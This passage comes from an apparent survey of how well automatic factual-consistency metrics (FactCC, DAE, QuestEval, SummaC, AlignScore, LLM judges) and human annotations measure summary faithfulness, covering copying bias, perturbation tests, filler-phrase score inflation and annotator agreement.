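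Researchers have used two methods to study what else affects the scores. One is to compare existing summaries and see which features tend to accompany high scores, though those features may also accompany accuracy. The other is to edit a summary and score it again, which shows the effect of that kind of edit only.

### Copying predicts the scores better than people's ratings do

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* compares FactCC and DAE with density, using the experts' ratings of 16 CNN/DM systems from SummEval. These are the Spearman correlations over single summaries:

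| Metric | With human ratings | With density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density correlates with the ratings about as strongly as DAE does, and significantly more strongly than FactCC does. But density doesn't check facts, so it gives a true summary and a false one the same value if they copy equally long passages.

A partial correlation estimates how much the metrics add to density. If *m* is the metric, *h* the human rating and *d* the density, the correlation between *m* and *h* with density held constant is

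r(m,h | d) = (r(m,h) − r(m,d) × r(d,h)) / √((1 − r(m,d)²)(1 − r(d,h)²)).

If density correlates with the ratings as strongly as DAE does (0.38), controlling for density lowers DAE's correlation to about 0.15 and FactCC's from 0.36 to about 0.18. By this estimate, both metrics carry a little information about consistency beyond copying.

The paper calls density a spurious correlate, meaning a feature that tracks human judgement on the usual test data but would stop doing so on data chosen to separate the two. In the paper's example from dialogue systems, a grammar checker would seem to be an excellent judge of reply quality if the test set contained only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense.

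To look for such a separation, the paper selected systems that were faithful without copying very long passages, which it defined as an average human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. The table shows how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the experts. Coverage is the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the article.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
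|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| Coverage | 57% | 27% |

If a metric merely became uninformative within the smaller group, its accuracy should fall to about 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. Its accuracy is instead 38%, so it ranks the less faithful system higher in 62 of every 100 pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of −0.24. A developer choosing between two systems in this group would do worse by picking the one with the higher score than by picking at random.

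The results for density and coverage suggest why. Within this group, the systems that copied more had slightly lower human ratings, so a score that rises with copying tends to rank them in the opposite order. A metric trained in the same paper to ignore density ranked these systems better, which supports this explanation.

The exact figure of 38% deserves less weight. The human averages in the group all lie between 4.5 and 5, so some of the differences may be noise, and one unusual system affects every pair that includes it. Comparing only similar systems also makes ranking harder for any metric, but that would normally bring accuracy closer to 50%, not below it.

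### Copying usually does reduce errors

A link between scores and copying is not in itself a fault. Copied text is usually accurate, so even a perfect metric would give higher average scores to systems that copy. Durmus, He and Diab observed in *FEQA* (2020) that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured the effect by making the same summarizer copy more or less. While the model generates a summary, their method multiplies its probability by a penalty for each copied passage:

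penalty = 2^(−L²/h²)

L is the length of the passage in words and h sets the strictness. With h = 4, a copied passage of four words halves the probability, and one of eight words divides it by 16. The inverse of the penalty rewards copying. For each setting, crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries. The densities in the table come from the full test sets.

| Setting | Density, CNN/DM model | Judged factual | Density, XSum model | Judged factual |
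|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for copying | – | – | 5.8 | 53.7% |
| Reward for copying | 28.9 | 94.8% | 3.0 | 51.7% |
| Normal | 15.4 | 91.2% | 2.4 | 45.3% |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 4.6 | 87.0% | 2.2 | 43.7% |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 2.2 | 76.7% | 1.9 | 40.7% |

Both models made more errors when they copied less. Only the setting changed within each column, so this is good evidence that discouraging a model from copying causes errors.

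The table also shows that the amount of copying is a poor measure of factuality. When both models' outputs had a density of 2.2, workers judged 76.7% of the CNN/DM model's sentences factual but only 43.7% of the XSum model's. A metric that responded only to density would give the two outputs the same score. One likely reason for the gap is that the XSum model was trained on reference summaries that contained a lot of unsupported content.

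A fair test of a metric therefore compares systems that copy about the same amount but differ in accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues' results for five CNN/DM systems include such a pair. Their abstractiveness scale runs from 0 for fully copied text to 100 for text that has no overlap with the source.

| System | Abstractiveness | Judged factual | DAE | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGConv | 5.5 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
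| BART | 16.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| BertSum | 14.1 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| AbsRL | 18.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| BottomUp | 17.2 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 72.9 |

BART and BottomUp are almost equally abstractive, but people judged BART's output factual far more often. DAE scores BART 19 points higher, so DAE's score must reflect something besides how much a summary copies. FactCC scores BART only 3 points higher.

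DAE ranks nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order as people did, and FactCC ranks seven correctly. Always ranking the less abstractive system higher would get eight right. FactCC's worst mistake is to score AbsRL 11 points above BART, although people scored it 10 points below. A preference for copying can't explain this, because AbsRL is the more abstractive of the two. FactCC may score AbsRL highly because AbsRL selects article sentences and rewrites them, which produces text similar to FactCC's training examples.

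Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, studied what the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness means for claims of progress. They used Gigaword, a dataset for generating news headlines from an article's first sentence. They split the training data into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from that sentence, and fine-tuned a BART model on each group. People judged 72% of the most abstractive model's headlines faithful, compared with 89% of the most extractive model's. The average scores of FactCC, DAE and another entailment model also rose with coverage.

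These four models form a baseline for how faithful a summarizer becomes simply by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues tested a summarizer trained only on the words that DAE had classified as factual. It was more faithful than a model trained on all the data (86.3% compared with 83.3%), but it also copied more (78.2% coverage compared with 76.1%). Linear interpolation between the two nearest baseline models gives a faithfulness of about 87.5% at that coverage, so training with DAE did no better than copying a little more would have done.

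But rewording does not have to cause errors. Ladhak and colleagues used human labels to pick the best headline from the four models, preferring faithful headlines and then abstractive ones. Of the chosen headlines, 98% were faithful, and their coverage was 63.6%, well below that of the model trained on all the data. A metric that penalizes rewording would make such headlines harder to find.

### Adding one error to a summary

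Comparisons between systems leave many differences uncontrolled. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues proposed five conditions for a factuality metric. One is sensitivity, which means that the score should follow the level of factuality. They warn that an insensitive metric could score a mostly false summary above one that is close to the reference.

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao et al., 2022) tested sensitivity with 889 pairs of summaries. Each pair consists of a CNN/DM reference summary and a copy that a writer edited slightly to introduce one error. The researchers specified the type of error for 693 pairs and let the writers choose it for the other 196. One reference summary said that two football clubs wanted to increase their quota of homegrown players, and the writer changed "homegrown" to "foreign". QuestEval's score fell, as it should, but FactCC's did not.

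The table shows how often the score fell after the change, and the AUC for telling original summaries from altered ones. The AUC compares an original with an altered summary, usually of a different article, and guessing would give 50. ROUGE-2 here is the share of the summary's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the article.

| Metric | Score fell, specified errors | Score fell, free choice | AUC, specified errors | AUC, free choice |
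|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 87.9% | 75.5% | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 85.7% | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 75.5% | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 73.0% | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 68.9% | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 48.0% | 57.2 | 51.5 |

Adding an error to a true summary usually lowers its DAE score, but DAE is not much better than chance at separating true from false summaries of different articles, because scores vary greatly among summaries for reasons unrelated to the added error. For example, if two true summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, an error that lowers the first score to 0.8 still leaves it above the second.

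Some of the originals contained errors of their own, which limits the AUC any metric could reach. Zhang and colleagues' workers labelled 84% of their sample of CNN/DM reference summaries as consistent. If the same share applied here, even a perfect yes/no metric would have an AUC of about 92. All the metrics scored far below that.

The scores could also have fallen because of unfamiliar wording. ROUGE-2, which compares two-word sequences and does not check meaning, fell in about two-thirds of the pairs. But when writers changed what somebody did, using information from the article, ROUGE-2 fell in only 52% of pairs, compared with 87% for DAE, 79% for QAFactEval, 69% for QuestEval, 61% for SummaC and 49% for FactCC. DAE and QAFactEval must therefore detect more than new two-word sequences.

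### Antonyms, numbers and names

In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) used a program to make changes on a larger scale, replacing words with their antonyms, editing numbers, replacing names and deleting clauses. Applying these four operations to six sets of sentences gave 24 tests. In a manual check of 50 examples for each operation, more than 90% had the right label.

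FactCC, DAE and the other four checkers in the study did badly on antonyms, but the raw accuracies are easy to misread. FactCC was right about 40.6% of sentences from reference summaries and 63.2% of such sentences with an antonym inserted. This looks like an improvement. However, the correct answer was "consistent" for all the original sentences and "inconsistent" for all the altered ones. Converting the accuracies into the share of sentences classified as inconsistent gives a clearer comparison:

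| Metric | Article sentences, original | Article sentences, antonym | Reference sentences, original | Reference sentences, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 27.5% | 34.9% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| DAE | 33.0% | 34.8% | 22.3% | 25.4% |

Replacing a word with its antonym raised the share of sentences flagged as unsupported by at most eight percentage points. For FactCC, the difference between copied and reworded sentences was 32 points, four times as large. Some reference sentences are unsupported, but probably too few to explain that difference. The comparison is approximate because only sentences containing a suitable word could be changed this way.

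DAE's results do not fit the simple explanation that metrics reward copying. It classified a third of the unaltered article sentences as inconsistent, a larger share than for the reference sentences. Article length may partly explain this, since a network that receives only the start of a long article lacks the text that supports a sentence taken from near the end. Chen and colleagues found this problem in 3.3% of the FactCC mistakes they inspected.

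Missing details were the most common reason for FactCC's mistakes, accounting for 31.4% of them. In one case, the article introduced Phil Rudd as the drummer of the rock band AC/DC, while the summary sentence called him just "Rudd" and left out his job. FactCC classified this true sentence as inconsistent. Another 17.0% of the mistakes involved different names or pronouns for the same person. Leaving out details and shortening names are normal parts of summarizing, so FactCC can penalize summaries that contain no factual error.

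Chen and colleagues then tested whether the training data caused the weakness. They trained one version of FactCC on half the original examples and another on the same half plus 34,912 examples with the new kinds of changes. The first version detected 27% of antonym errors in article sentences and the second detected 86%, while both accepted 77% to 78% of unaltered sentences. FactCC's network could therefore learn to detect antonyms but had lacked suitable examples. The tests used the same kinds of changes as the added examples, so the improvement may not extend to other errors.

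### Harmless edits and filler phrases

A score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay nearly the same when someone only rewords the text. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compares how scores respond to each kind of edit. It uses inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with minimal changes, and summaries that a GPT-4 model had edited without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences.

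One study tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and three newer trained metrics (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). It also prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 language model, to act as a judge.

| Metric | After a correction | After harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No meaningful rise | Little affected by an added source sentence |
| SummaC-Conv | No rise | Large rise from an added source sentence or filler |
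| UniEval, MiniCheck | Rise | Fall after harmless negation, rise from filler |
| AlignScore | Rise | Large rise from an added source sentence or filler |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rise | Mostly stable |

QuestEval's score did not respond to corrections either, so its stability is not an advantage. This may help explain why QuestEval barely separated GPT-3 from PEGASUS on XSum, although the human labels for the two models differed greatly.

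The harmless negations replaced a statement with an equivalent one containing "not". For example, the original said the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the new version said the author did not realize the test was not on that day. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave the negated versions lower scores.

The results for added source sentences are harder to interpret. Ramprasad and Wallace inserted a true but irrelevant sentence from the source into an inconsistent summary. For most metrics, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. But for a metric that averages over sentences, as SummaC does, some increase is correct. If one of two sentences is false, the source supports half of the summary's sentences, and adding a true sentence raises this to two-thirds.

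Adding phrases with no content can raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace found that "the document" and "document discusses" were among the word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. They then scored the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary is consistent with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points above real summaries with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction. For most of the trained metrics, this gain was often larger than the gain from using GPT-4 or Gemini instead of a small model to write the summary.

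One example, which the researchers selected for its large effect, shows SummaC-Conv's response:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| A claim that 147 people, 142 of them students, are in critical condition | 0.26 |
| "The summary entails the information the document discusses" | 0.99 |
| Both together | 0.85 |

The two separate scores average about 0.63, so averaging over sentences explains only part of the rise. The more basic problem is that a sentence that reports nothing from the source scores 0.99.

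These edits show that the scores can change without any change in the facts, but not how often this distorts an ordinary comparison of summarizers. Ramprasad and Wallace concede that the filler produces unusual inputs, although users apply the metrics to arbitrary text. Most of the study's test data also came from outside news, including dialogues, Reddit posts and medical conversations. The risk of distortion is greatest when a developer trains a summarizer to maximize the score, because training could then favour the filler.

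GPT-4 may also have introduced real errors into some "harmless" versions, in which case a lower score would be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some examples and believe such errors are rare. This objection applies less to the filler phrases, which they added without rewriting the summary.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied similar edits to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. SummaC-ZS and AlignScore were among the least reliable metrics, while UniEval and MiniCheck were more stable except with negation. Scores also depended on how much source text the metrics were given. When the researchers added two sentences on each side of every retrieved source sentence, AlignScore's average for unedited summaries of court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64,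 while SummaC-Conv's rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which of these scores were more accurate.

### When a language-model judge already knows the answer

GPT-4o-mini did best in Ramprasad and Wallace's editing tests, but its verdicts can depend on knowledge from its training as well as on the source. To measure this, they used claims from Wikipedia and false variants of them, each with a matching document. The document for a false claim is an altered article that supports it. This gives two comparisons:

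| Document | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | True in reality | False in reality | 0.2% |
| Altered article | False in reality | True in reality | 3.1% |

In both rows, the judge should prefer the supported summary. The average scores of supported and unsupported summaries also differed significantly less with the altered articles. Swapping the articles therefore showed that prior knowledge influenced the scores, although the altered articles might also be harder to follow for other reasons.

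The judge's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, had a modest influence. When the document contradicted that knowledge, the judge wrongly preferred the unsupported summary in only about 3% of cases. This figure would have been above 50% if prior knowledge had usually outweighed the document. The results therefore do not support a claim as strong as the one in the abstract of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (NeurIPS 2025), that the judge "likely relies more on parametric knowledge than on the provided source".

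The same conflict can arise with unaltered news articles. Suppose an article reports that a city has a new mayor, and a summary names the previous mayor as the current one. A judge whose training data predates the election might accept the summary. The experiment does not show how often this happens with real news.

### Right about the summary, wrong about the error

QA-based scorers seem well suited to locating errors because they give each phrase its own question and score. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tests this on BART and PEGASUS summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. It compares QuestEval and QAFactEval with a simple rule that marks a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as wrong if it does not occur in the article.

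The trivial rule located errors better than both metrics on all three datasets. On one set of XSum summaries, the two metrics were clearly better than the rule and DAE at classifying whole summaries, but much worse at locating the false phrases. A correct classification therefore doesn't show that the metric located the error.

True phrases can get low scores, mainly because the generated questions repeat errors from elsewhere in the summary. In one example, the summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but adds "for the past 15 years", which the article does not support. To check "matchbox labels", the metric may generate the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article has no answer to that question, so "matchbox labels" gets a low score.

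QAFactEval's questions are long, and in one set of inconsistent XSum summaries, about 99% of them repeated at least one unsupported word. The figure for QuestEval was 48%.

These repeated errors can help in judging a summary as a whole, because they occur only in summaries that are already inconsistent. But they make the size of the score hard to interpret. Suppose a summary produces ten questions and has one false phrase. If no other question repeats the phrase, nine answers match and the score is 0.9. If all the others repeat it and become unanswerable, the score is 0. The same number of errors can therefore lower one system's score far more than another's, depending on how its sentences combine facts.

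Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help locate errors. People wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, intermediate and long versions. None of these versions located errors better than QAFactEval's own questions. Short questions repeated fewer of the summary's errors but could be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" was clear for a summary that mentioned only Cambridgeshire, but the article also reported heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Choosing the best question for each phrase improved the results, but this required knowing in advance which phrases were wrong.

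The problem remained when people wrote the questions in place of the question generator, so poor question writing is not the main cause. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment-based scorers. Their evidence supports this for finding errors within a summary, but it is weaker for scoring whole summaries, because the question-answering metric QAFactEval had the highest AUC of the five metrics on Ma and colleagues' altered summaries, even though its scores for single phrases were unreliable.

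### Summaries that surface features misclassify

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested how far the metrics depend on surface features in general. They trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from features such as the overlap of word pairs and names, the proportion of new words, and the length of the source relative to the summary. The network then sorted other summaries by difficulty:

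- **Easy** summaries are those it classified correctly with high confidence.
- **Medium** summaries are those it classified with low confidence, rightly or wrongly.
- **Hard** summaries are those it classified wrongly despite higher confidence.

All the metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less. A metric whose mistakes were unrelated to surface features should do about equally well on all three groups. The decline shows that the metrics tend to go wrong on the same summaries as the small network, though they may rely on different features, since the test didn't vary the features themselves.

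Wrong human labels can produce a similar decline. In an invented set of 1,000 summaries, 100 have the wrong label. The small network judges 80% of all the summaries correctly, whether or not the label is right. Ignoring confidence, the summaries divide as follows:

| | Network agrees with label ("easy") | Network disagrees with label ("hard") |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 720 | 180 |
| Label is wrong | 20 | 80 |

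A metric that was always right would match 97% of the labels in the easy group but only 69% in the hard group, and every mismatch would be a mistake by the human annotators. Real data contain such mistakes too. Chen and colleagues inspected 140 apparent FactCC errors and attributed 9.8% to a wrong label. The sharper declines of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv are still evidence against those metrics, because every metric was compared with the same labels.

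## How reliable the human judgements are

When a metric and a human label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong. Annotators overlook errors, apply the rules differently and disagree about facts that an article only implies. In a sample of 160 XSum summaries, experts judged about 17% of the existing labels to be wrong. Even a metric that made no mistakes would be marked wrong on some of these summaries. But the metrics score so low on XSum that wrong labels probably explain only part of the shortfall.

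### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tang and colleagues list the annotators and their kappa for the nine datasets in AggreFact. In one of these, CLIFF, two experts labelled summaries word by word. Another is XEnt, which Cao, Dong and Cheung built from 800 XSum summaries for *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021).

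| Dataset | Annotators | Unit | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 3 crowd workers | sentence | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DM) |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | word | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DM) |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | sentence | 0.53 |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | summary | 0.70 |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | passage | 0.80 |
| XEnt | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | name, date or number | 0.81 |
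| FactCC's test data | 2 authors | summary | not reported |
| Polytope | 3 trained annotators | passage | not reported |
| Goyal and Durrett's data | 2 authors | passage | not reported |

Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare because kappa depends on the share of summaries that annotators pass. Suppose two annotators agree on 91% of summaries. If each of them passes half of the summaries, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.82. If each passes 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.50.

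Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 on whether a summary contained an extrinsic error but only 0.19 on intrinsic errors. Annotators seem to agree more when they judge smaller units of text. Pagnoni and colleagues chose sentence labels for FRANK after a pilot with ratings of whole summaries produced lower agreement. For long summaries of stories and medical papers, *LongEval* (2023) reports that judging single clauses reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

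### Crowd workers and experts

Kryściński and colleagues labelled FactCC's 931 development and 503 test examples themselves, because the crowd workers they tried agreed too little. The metric's designers therefore also decided which answers counted as correct. This does not seem to have favoured FactCC, since QAFactEval, SummaC-Conv and DAE all did better on that test set when QAFactEval's developers later compared them.

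Crowd workers can agree closely with an expert if they are trained. Pagnoni and colleagues gave their workers a tutorial, required a score above 85% on an entry test, and kept checking them with artificial errors. The majority vote of three workers then had a kappa of 0.86 with one expert on 201 sentences. In an earlier study by Falke and colleagues, the kappa was 0.65 with three workers and never exceeded 0.74, even with more than nine.

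Untrained workers did far worse in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which covered XSum summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and factual claims. The workers, from the platform Mechanical Turk, had a kappa of 0.07. Two of the researchers had a kappa of 0.49 on a set of disputed cases, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. The 0.85 shows that they could settle most disputes, but it does not measure independent agreement.

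Annotators can also agree with one another and still be wrong. When Fabbri and colleagues collected the SummEval ratings, the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round (0.49 compared with 0.41), but the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts' agreement rose to about 0.7 only after a second round.

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, found a similar problem with 96 summaries of short stories. Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries, Upwork freelancers accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted about half (the paper gives both 45% and 55%). Another group of Upwork freelancers judged each sentence separately and had a kappa of 0.85, but the researchers found errors in 19 summaries that this group had passed and missed errors that it had caught in 11 others. Stories leave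 more to interpretation than news does, so annotators probably miss fewer errors in news summaries.

### Ratings and rankings

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of asking crowd workers about consistency. Four fine-tuned systems summarised 100 articles from each dataset, and three workers judged each summary. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for single summaries. It also gives split-half reliability, the correlation between the system scores from two separate halves of the judgements.

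| Question | Alpha, CNN/DM | Split-half, CNN/DM | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rate from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Choose best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Choose both and rate the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Workers disagreed about most individual summaries, but their average ratings gave fairly stable system scores on XSum, where the systems differed clearly. On CNN/DM, the four systems' average ratings were within 0.16 points of each other on the five-point scale, and when the judgements were split in half, the two halves matched poorly. Having workers choose the best and worst summary was more reliable there, but this method can't show whether even the best summary is factually consistent. All the split-half figures are imprecise because they are based on only four systems.

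When 43 workers repeated their work a week later, their own ratings also changed, by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. Individual ratings from such workers are therefore a poor basis for a strict yes/no label, such as one that requires every annotator to give a 5.

### Contradictory and wrong labels

While merging the nine datasets, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two datasets labelled differently. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and XSumFaith, and the other two were in both FRANK and SummEval. FRANK contains only 1,000 XSum summaries, so at least about a tenth of the summaries it shares with XSumFaith had contradictory labels. No metric could match both sets of labels. Tang and colleagues corrected the 100 labels using their own judgement.

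XSumFaith's kappa of 0.80 is among the highest in the table, but Nahum and colleagues found many wrong labels in the dataset. They had four language models label 160 of its summaries, and the models' combined verdict differed from the existing label in 39.4% of cases. Two researchers rechecked these cases without seeing the existing label or the models' verdict, and concluded that 16.9% of the 160 labels were wrong, or about four in ten of the disputed ones. They did not recheck the labels that matched the models' verdict, so some of those may also be wrong.

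Across the study's four datasets, correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.81 to 0.93. A smaller model fine-tuned on the original kind of labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and from second place to eighth out of nine. Part of GPT-4's gain came from the correction method. GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select labels for review, so corrections could only move the labels towards the models' combined prediction.

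Annotators also reject summaries that the article supports. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, again using language models to select cases for human review. They classed 6.7% as mislabelled and 9.1% as ambiguous. Their sample from the CNN/DM part of AggreFact originally had 47 examples labelled inconsistent. After the review, the sample had 21 inconsistent, 62 consistent and 12 ambiguous examples.

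### Whole-summary labels and single false sentences

By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people who label whole summaries follow this rule. Consider an invented article about a ferry that ran aground, after which police questioned the captain. A summary has three sentences:

| Summary sentence | Supported by the article? |
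|---|---|
| The ferry ran aground on Tuesday. | Yes (1) |
| Rescuers brought all 84 passengers ashore. | Yes (1) |
| Police arrested the captain. | No (0) |

The minimum of the three values is 0, so the strict label is "inconsistent". Their mean is 0.67, and an annotator who judges by overall impression may label the summary "consistent". A metric that correctly rejects the summary would then score lower on agreement with human judgements.

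The datasets had no human labels for single sentences, so Zhang, Feng and Zhou had language models supply them. For each summary, they calculated the minimum and the mean of the sentence labels, and then correlated each with the human label for the whole summary. If annotators applied the strict rule and the model made no mistakes, the minimum would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human labels. The correlation *r* for the mean would be lower:

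r² = M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

Here M is the number of sentences per summary, and *p* is the probability that each sentence is supported, independently of the others. With three sentences and *p* = 0.8, the correlation *r* between the mean and the minimum of the sentence labels is 0.89. If the mean correlates with human judgements as well as the minimum does, that suggests annotators do not follow the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported, provided the model's sentence labels are accurate enough.

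The study used five language-model judges on four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN and HaluEval consist of CNN/DM summaries, and DiverSumm has longer summaries, averaging 8.5 sentences. AggreFact-Other also contains claims and answers to questions. Each cell shows the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
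| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean does at least as well as the minimum in 17 of the 20 comparisons. One false alarm by a judge changes the minimum more than the mean, so Zhang, Feng and Zhou labelled 492 sentences themselves to check the judges. The judges' error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%, and on each benchmark they were below the rate at which random mistakes alone could put the mean ahead. That calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions.

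AggreFact-Other and HaluEval gave the clearest results but are the least suitable benchmarks. In the sample from AggreFact-Other, 54% of the "sentences" were fragments or unclear, and human judges found that only 4% of the texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences, which are the only texts that can distinguish the minimum from the mean. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists HaluEval's annotator as ChatGPT. If that is correct, HaluEval's results are not evidence about human annotators.

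On AggreFact-CNN, the differences are at most 0.02, with margins of error of about 0.09. But small differences do not rule out that some annotators used an averaging rule. In a simulation with error-free sentence labels, the mean led by only 0.03 on this benchmark even when 60% of the whole-summary labels followed such a rule.

More direct evidence comes from a manual review by Zhang, Feng and Zhou. For each benchmark, they reviewed up to 25 summaries that had the label "consistent" but contained a sentence that all five judges rejected.

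| Benchmark | "Consistent" summaries with such a sentence | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The high confirmation rates apply only to sentences that all five judges rejected. On AggreFact-CNN, the confirmed errors would affect about 1% to 2% of the "consistent" labels. The true share of wrong labels is probably higher, because the judges miss errors. In a separate sample of 25 summaries, a human annotator found a mix of supported and unsupported sentences in 28%, while the judges found such a mix in 14% of the whole benchmark.

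The review shows that summaries labelled "consistent" can contain errors, but this can happen even if annotators aren't averaging across sentences. Suppose they follow the strict rule, rejecting a summary for any unsupported sentence, but notice each such sentence only 60% of the time. They would reject 60% of summaries with one unsupported sentence, 84% of those with two and 94% of those with three, so their labels would also follow the mean to some extent. Clearer rules would help annotators who tolerate small errors, while those who overlook them need smaller units of text to judge or more time.

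### Sentences that careful checkers decide differently

Some disagreements remain even when nobody has overlooked anything. Ding and colleagues sorted 2,044 sentences from summaries by language models, including GPT-5, according to what a checker needs in order to verify them:

- **Explicit support (61%).** The article contains an equivalent statement.
- **Inference (13%).** The article implies the sentence but does not state it. One article reported that Eugene would host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had in 2007. The summary added that this was not the first time.
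- **Outside knowledge (9%).** The sentence follows only from the article together with other facts. An article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary said that he had won the Masters six times. A reader who knows golf will accept this at once.
- **Ambiguity (under 1%).** The sentence has two readings. One summary said that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007, but not the move.

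Most of the remaining sentences were unsupported or contradicted the article. The sources included texts from fact-checking datasets, so the percentages for ordinary news may differ.

Seo and colleagues found a case of the third kind in AggreFact. To judge whether the article supported the summary, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. An annotator who doesn't follow football and a language model that recognizes the nickname can both apply the instructions correctly and still reach different verdicts.

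A summary can also add information from outside knowledge. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a BBC article referred to Jean-Claude Juncker only as "Mr Juncker", and the summary added his first name and his office, European Commission President. Both additions are correct.

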